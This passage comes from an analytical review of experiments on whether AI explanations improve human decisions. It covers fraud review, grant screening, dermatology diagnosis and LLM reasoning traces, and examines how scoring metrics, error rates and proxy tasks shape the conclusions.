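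Cohen and colleagues' puzzles would fail the first criterion, since nobody acts on the answer to a visual puzzle, and the LSAT questions do little better. The experiments still have value because such questions have agreed answers, students can do ten in a session, and the researcher can see exactly which errors people caught. They can show that reasoning text can help someone check an argument, but not whether it will help a lawyer with a deadline and a forty-page contract.

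### The AI keeps changing

The fifth criterion is the only one that can change while the dataset stays the same. For contracts, the best published system had an average F1 score of 59.6, where 100 is perfect, for recognising statements that agree with the contract or contradict it. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues trained a newer model, Flan-T5-3B, on the same task and reached 84.1. On the scientific claims, they improved on the earlier score by 22.8 points. Researchers who trusted the published figures would have concluded that these systems were too weak to work with people.

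On the clinical trials, the new model still scored only 48.5, so they advised against studying human-AI teams on that task until a stronger model was available. A model can also have a good average score but be weak on the answer that matters most. The contract model was right 92.5% of the time when it predicted that a statement agreed with the contract, but only 68.7% of the time when it predicted a contradiction. A legal assistant would therefore have much more reason to check a predicted contradiction than a predicted agreement.

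These figures are from 2024, and Flan-T5-3B is tiny by late-2026 standards. The more common risk now is that the AI is too strong for the experiment. Even in Cohen and colleagues' work, the 60% accuracy reflects the ten questions they picked rather than the models' overall ability. DCNet solves 87.9% of puzzles in the standard test set, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 10 of the 16 in their earlier experiment, which revealed the label and the explanation in stages. So whether this task meets the fifth criterion depends on which of the two models the researcher uses.

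The more accurate the AI, the less an explanation can improve decisions. If the AI is right 98% of the time, a person who follows every label scores 98%, and a perfect explanation could add only two points. Errors are also rarer, so a study needs more decisions to observe how people respond to them. Observing 400 responses to wrong labels takes 1,000 decisions when the AI is wrong 40% of the time, and 20,000 when it is wrong 2% of the time. Selecting hard cases reduces the number of decisions needed, but participants then see an AI that is much less reliable than the one they would use at work, and they may learn to check it more often than they would there.

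### Two versions of a fraud experiment

Even two realistic experiments on the same problem produced conflicting results. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) asked professional fraud analysts to review real transactions. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the risk score from a fraud-detection model already in use, and finally an explanation as well. Jesus and colleagues compared three popular explanation methods, all of which show how much each fact about the transaction contributed to the score.

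The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data, with no AI. Adding the AI's score made them faster but less accurate. All three kinds of explanation then improved accuracy over the score alone, but the analysts were still less accurate than they had been without the AI. The stages came in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could also have contributed to these differences.

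*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a modified version of the first experiment, run by a team that again included Jesus. They kept the fraud task and again tested three explanation methods, but removed several simplifications that had made the first experiment unlike the analysts' ordinary work. This time they found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful.

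One change was to score decisions by their financial consequences. This can reverse a study's conclusion even when people make the same decisions, because accuracy counts every transaction equally, however much money is at stake. Suppose an explanation helps an analyst stop four more frauds of £20 each, but also leads the analyst to approve one fraud of £500. The analyst gets three more cases right overall, but the shop is £420 worse off.

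The second experiment is the better guide to whether that kind of business should pay for these explanations, but it does not prove that the first result was false. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so comparing the two experiments does not show which change removed the benefit. Both experiments used a real task, real data and real users, yet their results differed, so that description is too loose to guarantee a stable answer.

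### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

Whether a case is fraud is a matter of fact, but many organisations use AI for decisions with no agreed right answer, which makes it harder to say whether an explanation helped. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 72 experts connected to the programme and 156 evaluators from a wider community screened 48 real proposals for a 2024 competition on health equity and decided which should go on to the next round.

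Evaluators worked without AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4 (a label-only condition), or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these three conditions. The scoring guide included objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts in the application, and subjective criteria, which called for an opinion.

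In a draft from 2024, Lane and colleagues reported that evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Adding a rationale to the AI's advice made no significant difference on objective criteria, but on subjective criteria it made evaluators 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

This pattern fits the cost-of-checking account. An evaluator can look up whether a project has a working prototype, so a paragraph about it adds little. The paragraph had more influence on whether evaluators judged an idea original enough, which no document can settle. The draft also used mouse clicks to measure how closely evaluators engaged with the AI's advice. Those who clicked more on recommendations to fail a proposal on objective grounds overrode them more often, especially when the AI gave a rationale. Engagement may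 not have caused the overrides, because someone who already disagrees has a reason to look further.

All of these findings concern how often people followed the AI, so they can't show whether following it was wise. The draft stressed that creative evaluation lacks the kind of correct answer a diagnosis has. Readers could easily take more compliance as a success. For example, *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the early draft, described the AI with rationales as "particularly effective" for subjective criteria because evaluators were more likely to follow it.

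Later versions measured the decisions against expert evaluations. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record experiments, lists decision quality among the outcomes, so it was part of the plan from the start. In a 2025 conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues analysed 3,002 screening decisions. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people without it. People given rationales followed the AI's recommendations more often than those given recommendations alone, but their decisions were no better.

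The 2026 version reports worse results for rationales. Wright (2026), writing for the trade publication iStart in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its conclusion that recommendations alone improved decision quality and narrative explanations did not. Rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject proposals. Some of this advice was wrong, and evaluators turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

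| Version | How the researchers judged decisions | Conclusion about rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, 2024 | Mainly by how often evaluators failed proposals and followed the AI | People follow the AI more on subjective criteria |
| Conference paper, 2025 | Against expert evaluations | Better than no AI, no better than a bare recommendation |
| 2026 version | Against an independent expert panel | No improvement in quality, and more good proposals rejected |

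The evaluators and proposals were the same throughout. Adding a benchmark made it possible to assess the quality of the evaluators' decisions, not just the rationales' influence on them, and the results were much less favorable to the rationales.

The second and third conclusions may differ less than they appear to. Suppose bare recommendations raise quality by 6 points over no AI, and recommendations with rationales raise it by 3 points, each with a standard error of 2. The first gain is statistically significant and the second isn't, but the 3-point difference between them may not be significant either. A finding that labels helped and explanations didn't can therefore describe two groups whose results don't differ significantly. The claim that rationales did harm depends on the direct comparison between those groups, and the most important evidence for it is the increase in wrongly rejected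 proposals.

That evidence also comes from only 48 proposals. Each received about 63 of the 3,002 decisions, so the experiment measures quite precisely how people responded to these particular proposals. But only the proposals that GPT-4 wrongly recommended rejecting can show whether its rationales lead people to discard good ideas. If there were eight of those, one unusually convincing rationale could noticeably affect the result. Adding evaluators wouldn't fix this, so the researchers would need more proposals.

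An expert panel is a reasonable benchmark for a first screening, where the aim is to pass on what later judges would want to see. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows Whitepaper* uses it this way and reports that AI help brought reviewers, especially novices, closer to expert evaluations. A panel is less suited to testing whether rationales screen out unconventional ideas with high potential, because it may undervalue those ideas too. The projects' later outcomes would be better evidence, but a rejected project may fail simply because it was rejected.

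## Does the verdict depend on what is asked and how it is scored?

At MIT Solve, the researchers' verdict on written rationales changed when they judged the same decisions against an expert panel. What researchers ask participants can matter just as much.

### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that used the same 24 photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four plates it considered similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

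In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide, a common proxy task called forward simulation. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's label, and 65 saw the label with an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations had example plates for half the questions and ingredient lists for the other half.

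| | Predicting the AI, examples | Predicting the AI, ingredients | Deciding, examples | Deciding, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Right answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the examples, while people who made decisions preferred the ingredient lists. But the people making decisions caught more of the AI's errors with examples (p = 0.01), so a designer who chose the explanation they said they trusted would have left them more exposed to mistakes. Performance on the prediction task would not have revealed the advantage of examples either, since people predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

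The proxy failed only in part. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either experiment, so the prediction task was right on that measure. It failed to predict the difference in how people handled errors, which is usually what researchers want to know. Because the study compared only one pair of explanations, it shows that a proxy can mislead but not how often.

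Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention caused the reversal. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but they can ignore it when judging a plate of food themselves. The team also watched 11 people make the decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as in the prediction task. Talking through each answer may have forced them to engage with the explanations. But 11 people is a small sample, and the two online experiments also differed in pay ($2 and $5) and in whether the explanation revealed the AI's answer.

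Accuracy in the decision experiment was also higher with explanations (74%) than with the label only (68%) or without AI (46%). The difference between explanations and the label only was significant (p = 0.02), but the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as if each came from a different person. If people's true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 6-point gain would be only about 1.7 standard errors. The comparison between examples and ingredients doesn't have this problem, because each person saw both.

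### Does a more correct explanation help people predict?

Much research on explanations computes a formal score instead of testing people, even on a proxy task. A popular score is correctness, which measures how closely an explanation matches what the AI actually used. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether a higher correctness score helps people predict the AI.

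The 200 participants saw jagged curves, each containing either a peak or a valley that determined the AI's answer. Random ups and downs of similar size hid the peak or valley, and a heatmap highlighted the part of the curve the AI had supposedly used. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted stretch covered the correct part. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

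| Correctness of the heatmap | Accuracy at predicting the AI | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not reported in the text |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy clearly fell when correctness dropped from 100% to 70%, but hardly changed between 70% and 55%, where the data rule out a drop of 10 points or more. A developer who raised a method's correctness from 55% to 70% could therefore publish a much better score without helping anybody. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

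Even people who predicted well did not always correctly describe how the AI worked. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. Only 12 of those 23 named peaks and valleys as the pattern, while nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. People's ratings of the explanations were weakly to moderately related to their accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly unrelated otherwise.

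Baer and colleagues accept that success at predicting an AI's output may not carry over to decisions made with it. But they consider it a minimal requirement, because an explanation that can't help people predict the AI in a simple setting is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This argument is plausible for heatmaps, which only describe what the AI used. It is less convincing for reasoning text, which can also contain evidence about the case. A student can check an objection to an LSAT option without being able to predict the AI's next answer. The simulated AI was also never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a correct explanation helps people notice mistakes.

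### Ten scores for the same decisions

Researchers who study real decisions still have to choose how to score them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and eight underreliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance, the two switching rates that Schemmer and colleagues introduced.

To see how these scores relate, suppose the legal assistant has to say whether each of 100 contracts allows a certain disclosure. The assistant answers once alone and once after seeing the AI's label, which is right on 80 contracts.

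| First answer | AI's label | Final answer | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |

All the scores below come from these 100 decisions. The formulas for agreement, switching and accuracy after disagreement follow *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's overestimation of their own ability affects their reliance on AI.

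| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final answers | 77 of 100 (77%) |
| Agreement | Final answers that match the label | 79 of 100 (79%) |
| Switching | Switches to the label, where the first answer differed from it | 15 of 36 (42%) |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers, where the first answer differed from the label | 21 of 36 (58%) |
| Overreliance | Final answers that match a wrong label | 11 of 20 (55%) |
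| Underreliance | Final answers that reject a right label | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right label after a wrong first answer | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against a wrong label | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Hit rate | Right labels accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| False-acceptance rate | Wrong labels accepted | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The 55% overreliance figure includes the eight contracts on which the assistant had already made the same mistake as the AI without its help. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that such cases can't show whether a person relied on the AI, and Schemmer and colleagues' rates exclude them.

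But leaving them out could miss real harm from the AI's agreement, because an assistant who was unsure of the first answer might have returned to the contract if the AI had disagreed. The least common of the three definitions in Raees and Papangelis' review does count these cases, as "detrimental reliance", but the answers alone can't show whether the label had any influence.

Including a group that works without AI partly solves this problem. If unaided people give the AI's wrong answer on 40% of these contracts and people with the label do so on 55%, the label has raised the rate by 15 points. This comparison doesn't require people to commit to a first answer, a step that might itself change how they use the advice.

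The overlap between the AI's errors and the mistakes people would make on their own matters less when researchers compare explanations with the label alone. Random assignment gives both groups about the same share of people who would have made the mistake anyway. If 55% of the label-only group and 60% of the explanation group accept the same wrong labels, the explanation has probably raised acceptance by about five points, whatever the overlap. Overlap is a problem only for the claim that 60% of people relied on the AI's errors, because some of them would have made the same mistakes without the AI.

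### Separating discrimination from a readiness to accept

A hit rate of 85% could belong to someone who checks labels carefully or to someone who accepts nearly everything. The false-acceptance rate helps distinguish them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of discrimination, *d′*, and a measure of bias, *c*:

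*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-acceptance rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-acceptance rate)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong labels equally often has a *d′* of 0. A negative *c* means a tendency to accept labels. The legal assistant has a *d′* of 0.91 and a *c* of −0.58, so they can spot wrong labels to some extent but have a clear tendency to accept whatever label they are shown.

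Accuracy mixes the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how, with a model in which a person and an AI make independent errors on yes-or-no questions. If the person is right with probability *p*ₕ and the AI with probability *p*ₐ, then

accuracy = *p*ₕ*p*ₐ + *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₐ)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*ₕ)*p*ₐ*H*.

Here *H* and *F* are the shares of good and bad advice, respectively, that the person takes when they disagree with the AI. *H* therefore equals relative AI reliance, and 1 − *F* equals relative self-reliance.

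Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time works with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and can't tell its good advice from its bad. If an explanation leads the person to follow the AI in 75% of their disagreements instead of 25%, and changes nothing else, the accuracy of the person's final decisions rises from 65% to 75%. If the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 60%, the same change lowers accuracy from 75% to 65%. Judged by accuracy, the explanation would appear to help in the first case and harm in the second, though it had the same effect on behaviour in both.

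Similar accuracy can also hide differences in how people reach decisions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with a hypothesis-driven design, which helps people weigh possible answers. Overall accuracy was similar, but the recommendations led people to settle for less evidence, and subject expertise did not prevent this.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* provides a fairly clean example of an explanation persuading people without informing them. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI that made one assessment from photographs and another from technical specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the advice was right, but people who could see the agreement followed the advice more often.

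### Do reasoning traces persuade without informing?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, make the same criticism of reasoning traces, the text that some language models generate before they answer. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve, but easy enough that they could follow an explanation. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

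The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- the full reasoning trace;
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words;
- a one-sided justification, which another model wrote after being told to explain why the answer was correct;
- a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

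In the two-sided condition, the model also had to argue against correct answers. For one correctly solved integral, it mostly listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half.

Palod and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is the hit rate. Since half of the answers were wrong, these two figures determine the false-acceptance rate:

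false-acceptance rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

For traces, precision was 57.9% and recall 76.0%, which gives 76.0 × 42.1 / 57.9 = 55.3%. The same calculation for every group gives these results:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 | 0.57 | −0.42 |
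| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided justification | 75% | 58% | 17 | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read traces discriminated between right and wrong answers about as well as people who read two-sided explanations. The figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Trace readers were also more willing to accept answers, so the traces do seem to have been persuasive. But if traces had only persuaded people, raising acceptance of right answers to 76% and leaving discrimination at 0.19, people would have accepted about 70% of the wrong answers rather than 55%.

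The acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues publish directly differ from these by a point or two, apparently because the two sets of figures include slightly different numbers of people. The published rates are even less favourable to the claim, with people accepting 54.2% of wrong answers when shown the answer only and 54.0% when shown traces. By these rates, summaries made people both accept more right answers (66.0%, against 60.4% with the answer only) and accept fewer wrong ones (51.0%, against 54.2%), although Palod and colleagues write that only two-sided explanations did both.

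Another of their scores, F0.5, combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight, because accepting a wrong answer may be worse than rejecting a right one. They report 0.606 for two-sided explanations, the best result, and 0.589 for traces. But applying their formula to the precision and recall they report for traces gives 0.608, so the two are practically tied.

None of this proves that traces inform people. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 13 points larger with traces than with the answer only, but this difference has a standard error of about 10 points, even assuming that all judgments are independent. The same is true of two-sided explanations. Four of the eight problems were also the same for everyone, so half of the judgments of wrong answers concern only two problems. Palod and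 colleagues report no significance tests. For both kinds of text, their data are compatible with either a useful gain or no gain in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Their main score, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group with no explanation at all:

| What people saw | False trust | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
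| Answer only | 47.3% | not asked |
| One-sided justification | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Two-sided explanation | 40.9% | 72.4% |

This contradicts Palod and colleagues' statement that traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased false trust over the baseline. In a footnote, they attribute the high baseline to participants who knew too little to judge a bare answer. That is probably right, because anyone who accepts answers at random will have a false trust equal to the AI's error rate, here 50%. Because false trust depends on the error rate, it can't be compared across experiments with different error rates. If the AI were right 90% of the time and readers of traces accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their false trust would fall from 42% to about 7%.

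Helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to how well people judged the answers, as were the ratings of trust and preference in the food experiment. People most often found one-sided justifications helpful, but they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with traces, which they liked least. They accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they called helpful and 36% of the others. Based on the published percentages, about 45% of the traces they called helpful came with wrong answers, compared with about 56% of those they called unhelpful. A confusing trace may therefore have been a weak sign that the answer was wrong. However, people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

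The results also varied with whether people thought they could solve the problem given more time. When they said they could, accuracy was highest with two-sided explanations (64.0%, against 61.7% with traces and 47.4% with the answer only). When they said they couldn't, which is the situation the experiment was meant to simulate, accuracy was highest with traces (58.9%, against 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 46.7% with the answer only). These subgroups are too small to rank traces against two-sided explanations.

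### Could participants have known the best answer?

All of these scores depend on whether the AI turned out to be right, so someone can make a good decision and still score badly. If a person knows only that the AI is right in nine cases out of ten, the best policy is to accept every label, but one label in ten will then count as overreliance.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can call decisions flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best ones. They call a task that provides this information a well-defined decision problem. Participants need to know what might be true, which actions they can take and how the researchers will score each result. They also need to know, or be able to work out, how likely each possibility is given what they see.

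One of their examples is an AI that predicts whether a flight will be delayed. In a simplified version, people learn that the AI is right 80% of the time, both for delayed flights and for punctual ones, but not how often flights are delayed. If half are delayed, a predicted delay is right 80% of the time and people should heed it. If only 10% are delayed, then out of 100 flights the AI will correctly flag eight and wrongly flag 18, so a predicted delay is right only 31% of the time. A participant who ignores the warning might be underrelying on the AI or reasoning well, depending on the delay rate, which the participant doesn't know.

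The scoring rule matters in the same way. In another version of the example, participants gain or lose money as follows:

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

Someone who thinks a flight has a 40% chance of being delayed can expect to lose 10 cents by booking it and gain 2 cents by not booking it. Not booking is the better choice whenever the chance of a delay is above about 36%, even if the flight will probably be on time. Researchers who score accuracy will count many of these sensible decisions not to book as mistakes.

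Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments from Lai and colleagues' survey. In 39 of them, researchers could score participants' decisions against a right answer, and in all 39 they drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants a well-defined problem, seven in every condition and three in some. For another four, the description of the procedure was too vague to tell. Only seven of the 39 consistently used the same rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers.

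Selecting cases to fix the AI's error rate can also leave participants with the wrong idea of how accurate the AI is. Hullman and colleagues often found that researchers had told participants the AI's accuracy on a test set, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half of the answers were wrong. A participant who expected a chatbot to be right most of the time would reasonably have accepted most answers, and would have looked too trusting. The payment scheme also penalised accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one equally, while F0.5 treats accepting a wrong answer as worse, so participants could lower their score by answering in the way that paid best.

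One objection to giving participants exact probabilities is that doctors and lawyers rarely know them in their work, so the experiment becomes less realistic. Hullman and colleagues reply that people in real life have their own goals and knowledge, which leaving out information doesn't recreate in a laboratory. Researchers who rely on participants' background knowledge are partly testing whether it happens to match the cases in the study. This concern is smaller for professionals who review an ordinary sample of their own cases, such as the fraud analysts, than for online participants doing an unfamiliar task.

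Much of the evidence on explanations still holds under this requirement. Researchers can still conclude from a randomised experiment that an explanation raised accuracy, or that it made people accept more wrong labels. To show that the people who accepted those labels decided badly, they would also have to compare participants' scores with the best score anyone could have achieved from the same information. The same reasoning lets them calculate how much an explanation could improve that best score.

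## How do the participants, the AI's error rate and the order of events change the effect?

Researchers who test AI explanations must choose who takes part, how often the AI errs, and whether people answer before or after they see its label. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report two large experiments with photographs of skin that are relevant to all three choices. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures below come from the December 2025 preprint.

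In the first experiment, 623 lay people each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Half the photographs showed melanomas. An image-recognition model labelled each photograph, and Xu and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was right on 10 of the 12 for every participant.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with the most likely first. Most photographs showed one of four conditions, such as Lyme disease or atopic dermatitis, and the rest showed one of 30 others. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Another 320 participants, all medical students, did the same task.

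Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays: the label with the AI's confidence, a heatmap, three similar photographs, or reasoning text. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the text after receiving the label. It gave reasons for that label even when the label was wrong, because it did not make its own diagnosis.

They also randomised the order. In the human-first order, people answered alone and then again with the AI. In the AI-first order, they answered with the AI and then again after it had disappeared. Only the human-first order shows how much people changed their minds:

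| Change in accuracy, in points | Label and confidence | Heatmap | Similar photographs | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| Lay people, AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| Lay people, overall | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |
| Physicians, first diagnosis | +25.8 | +21.6 | +21.0 | +17.7 |
| Physicians, any of three diagnoses | +45.0 | +48.8 | +43.8 | +36.9 |

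Lay people gained 2.9 points more with reasoning text than with the label and confidence, but this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.102). There is somewhat stronger evidence that the text made them follow the AI more. It added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when the AI was wrong. Neither figure is significant alone, but their sum is (11.3 points, p = 0.032). The sum would not be significant after the usual correction for comparing three kinds of explanation with the same baseline.

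### How the error rate decides the verdict

The overall effect on lay people depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share *p* of cases, then

change in accuracy = *p* × (change when right) + (1 − *p*) × (change when wrong).

With the AI right on 10 of 12 photographs, this gives

reasoning text: 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1 = +7.7 points

label and confidence: 0.833 × 8.6 − 0.167 × 14.6 = +4.7 points.

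These match the measured gains apart from rounding. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, making the same point. She said wrong advice hurt lay people more than right advice helped them, but they gained overall because the team had trained very good models.

If the AI got worse but people responded to right and wrong labels as before, the text's advantage over the label would be 4.8*p* − 6.5(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of labels that are right. The advantage would fall to zero at *p* = 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%.

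| Share of labels that are right | Gain with label and confidence | Gain with reasoning text | Advantage of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 | +4.2 |
| 83.3% | +4.7 | +7.7 | +2.9 |
| 75% | +2.8 | +4.8 | +2.0 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 | −0.9 |

An experimenter who picked photographs with half the labels wrong would therefore report that the text did harm, and one who picked an AI that was right 95% of the time would report a sizeable benefit, even though participants would have behaved the same way in both experiments. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing the two changes separately, which lets readers calculate the effect at their own system's error rate.

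The table also shows that, as the AI's accuracy falls, both displays become worse than no AI before the text loses its advantage. People with the label and confidence do worse than people without AI once the AI's accuracy falls below about 63%, and people with the text do so below about 61%. On these figures, whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth showing, the text gives higher average accuracy, but it makes the results worse for people whose label is wrong.

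The 58% is only a rough estimate. The data would also fit a text that adds 2 points when the AI is right and subtracts 10 when it is wrong. The two displays would then do equally well when the AI is 83% accurate, as it was in the study by Xu and colleagues.

### Why people may respond differently to a worse AI

People would probably trust an AI that is right 58% of the time less than one that is right 83% of the time, but the calculation assumes they would trust both equally. Someone who has caught the AI in an obvious mistake may check its next label more carefully, which would reduce both the losses from wrong labels and the gains from right ones.

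A weaker AI would also make different mistakes. A good model's errors tend to fall on difficult cases, where lay people know too little to challenge a plausible list of reasons. A poor model would also label some ordinary moles as melanomas, and people might reject those labels whatever the text said. If so, each wrong label would cause a loss smaller than 21.1 points, and the text could keep its advantage even when the AI was right less than 58% of the time.

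The mix of cases also changes the effect. The AI raised lay people's accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only half a point on melanomas, which could easily be chance. The overall gain therefore depends on the share of melanomas, which here was half the photographs. If one photograph in 20 were a melanoma, the same two figures would give an average gain of about 10.6 points instead of 5.8, nearly all of it from fewer false alarms.

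A direct test of the error rate's effect would give different groups AIs of different accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe such a test by Groh and colleagues, who gave physicians an AI that was right either 84% or 47% of the time. The gap in the physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin narrowed with the more accurate AI and widened with the less accurate one. The experiment tested the AI's help in general rather than its explanations, but it shows that the error rate can reverse the direction of an effect.

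The physicians in the newer study may have had an unrealistically good AI. The model's accuracy on test images averaged 47.8% across the four main diseases, but Xu and colleagues selected photographs to raise it to about 79%. The lay people's AI didn't need this adjustment, because its balanced accuracy in testing was 85.0%, close to the 83.3% they saw.

People who photograph a mole and ask a chatbot can't count on 83% accuracy either. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, gave 200 skin lesions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each diagnosed about 42% of them correctly, while a small image network from 2015, retrained on skin photographs, got 62% right. These figures can't go into the table above because the test was harder, with six possible diagnoses and only lesions that had worried a clinician enough to take a biopsy. But the language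 models' ability to write a convincing explanation evidently didn't guarantee a good diagnosis.

### The error rates in other experiments

Experimenters have chosen very different error rates for the AI. Half the labels were wrong in Palod and colleagues' study, 40% in Cohen and colleagues', and 25% in both Buçinca and colleagues' study and the study of used-car prices. The AI made no errors in Baer and colleagues' prediction task.

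A high error rate gives researchers more responses to wrong labels. Each lay person in the dermatology study saw only two such labels. But a high error rate also makes any explanation that encourages people to follow the AI look worse, so the average score from such a study is a poor guide to a system that is usually right.

The error rate can't explain all of the conflict, though. Based on the dermatology figures, there should be almost no difference between the text and the label when 60% of labels are right. Yet at that rate, Cohen and colleagues' students gained 24 points from reasoning text on the law school questions, perhaps because those reasons were easier to check than the dermatology ones. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border still has to judge whether it is irregular enough to be a concern.

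### Are experts harder to mislead?

In the dermatology study, reasoning text ranked first among the four displays for lay people and last for physicians. These rankings are not enough to conclude that explanations help the public and hinder doctors. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but physicians scored only 8.1 points higher with the label and confidence than with the text, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.205). The 95% interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for the text to a 4.4-point advantage. The ranking also depends on the scoring, because heatmaps came first when Xu and colleagues counted all three diagnoses.

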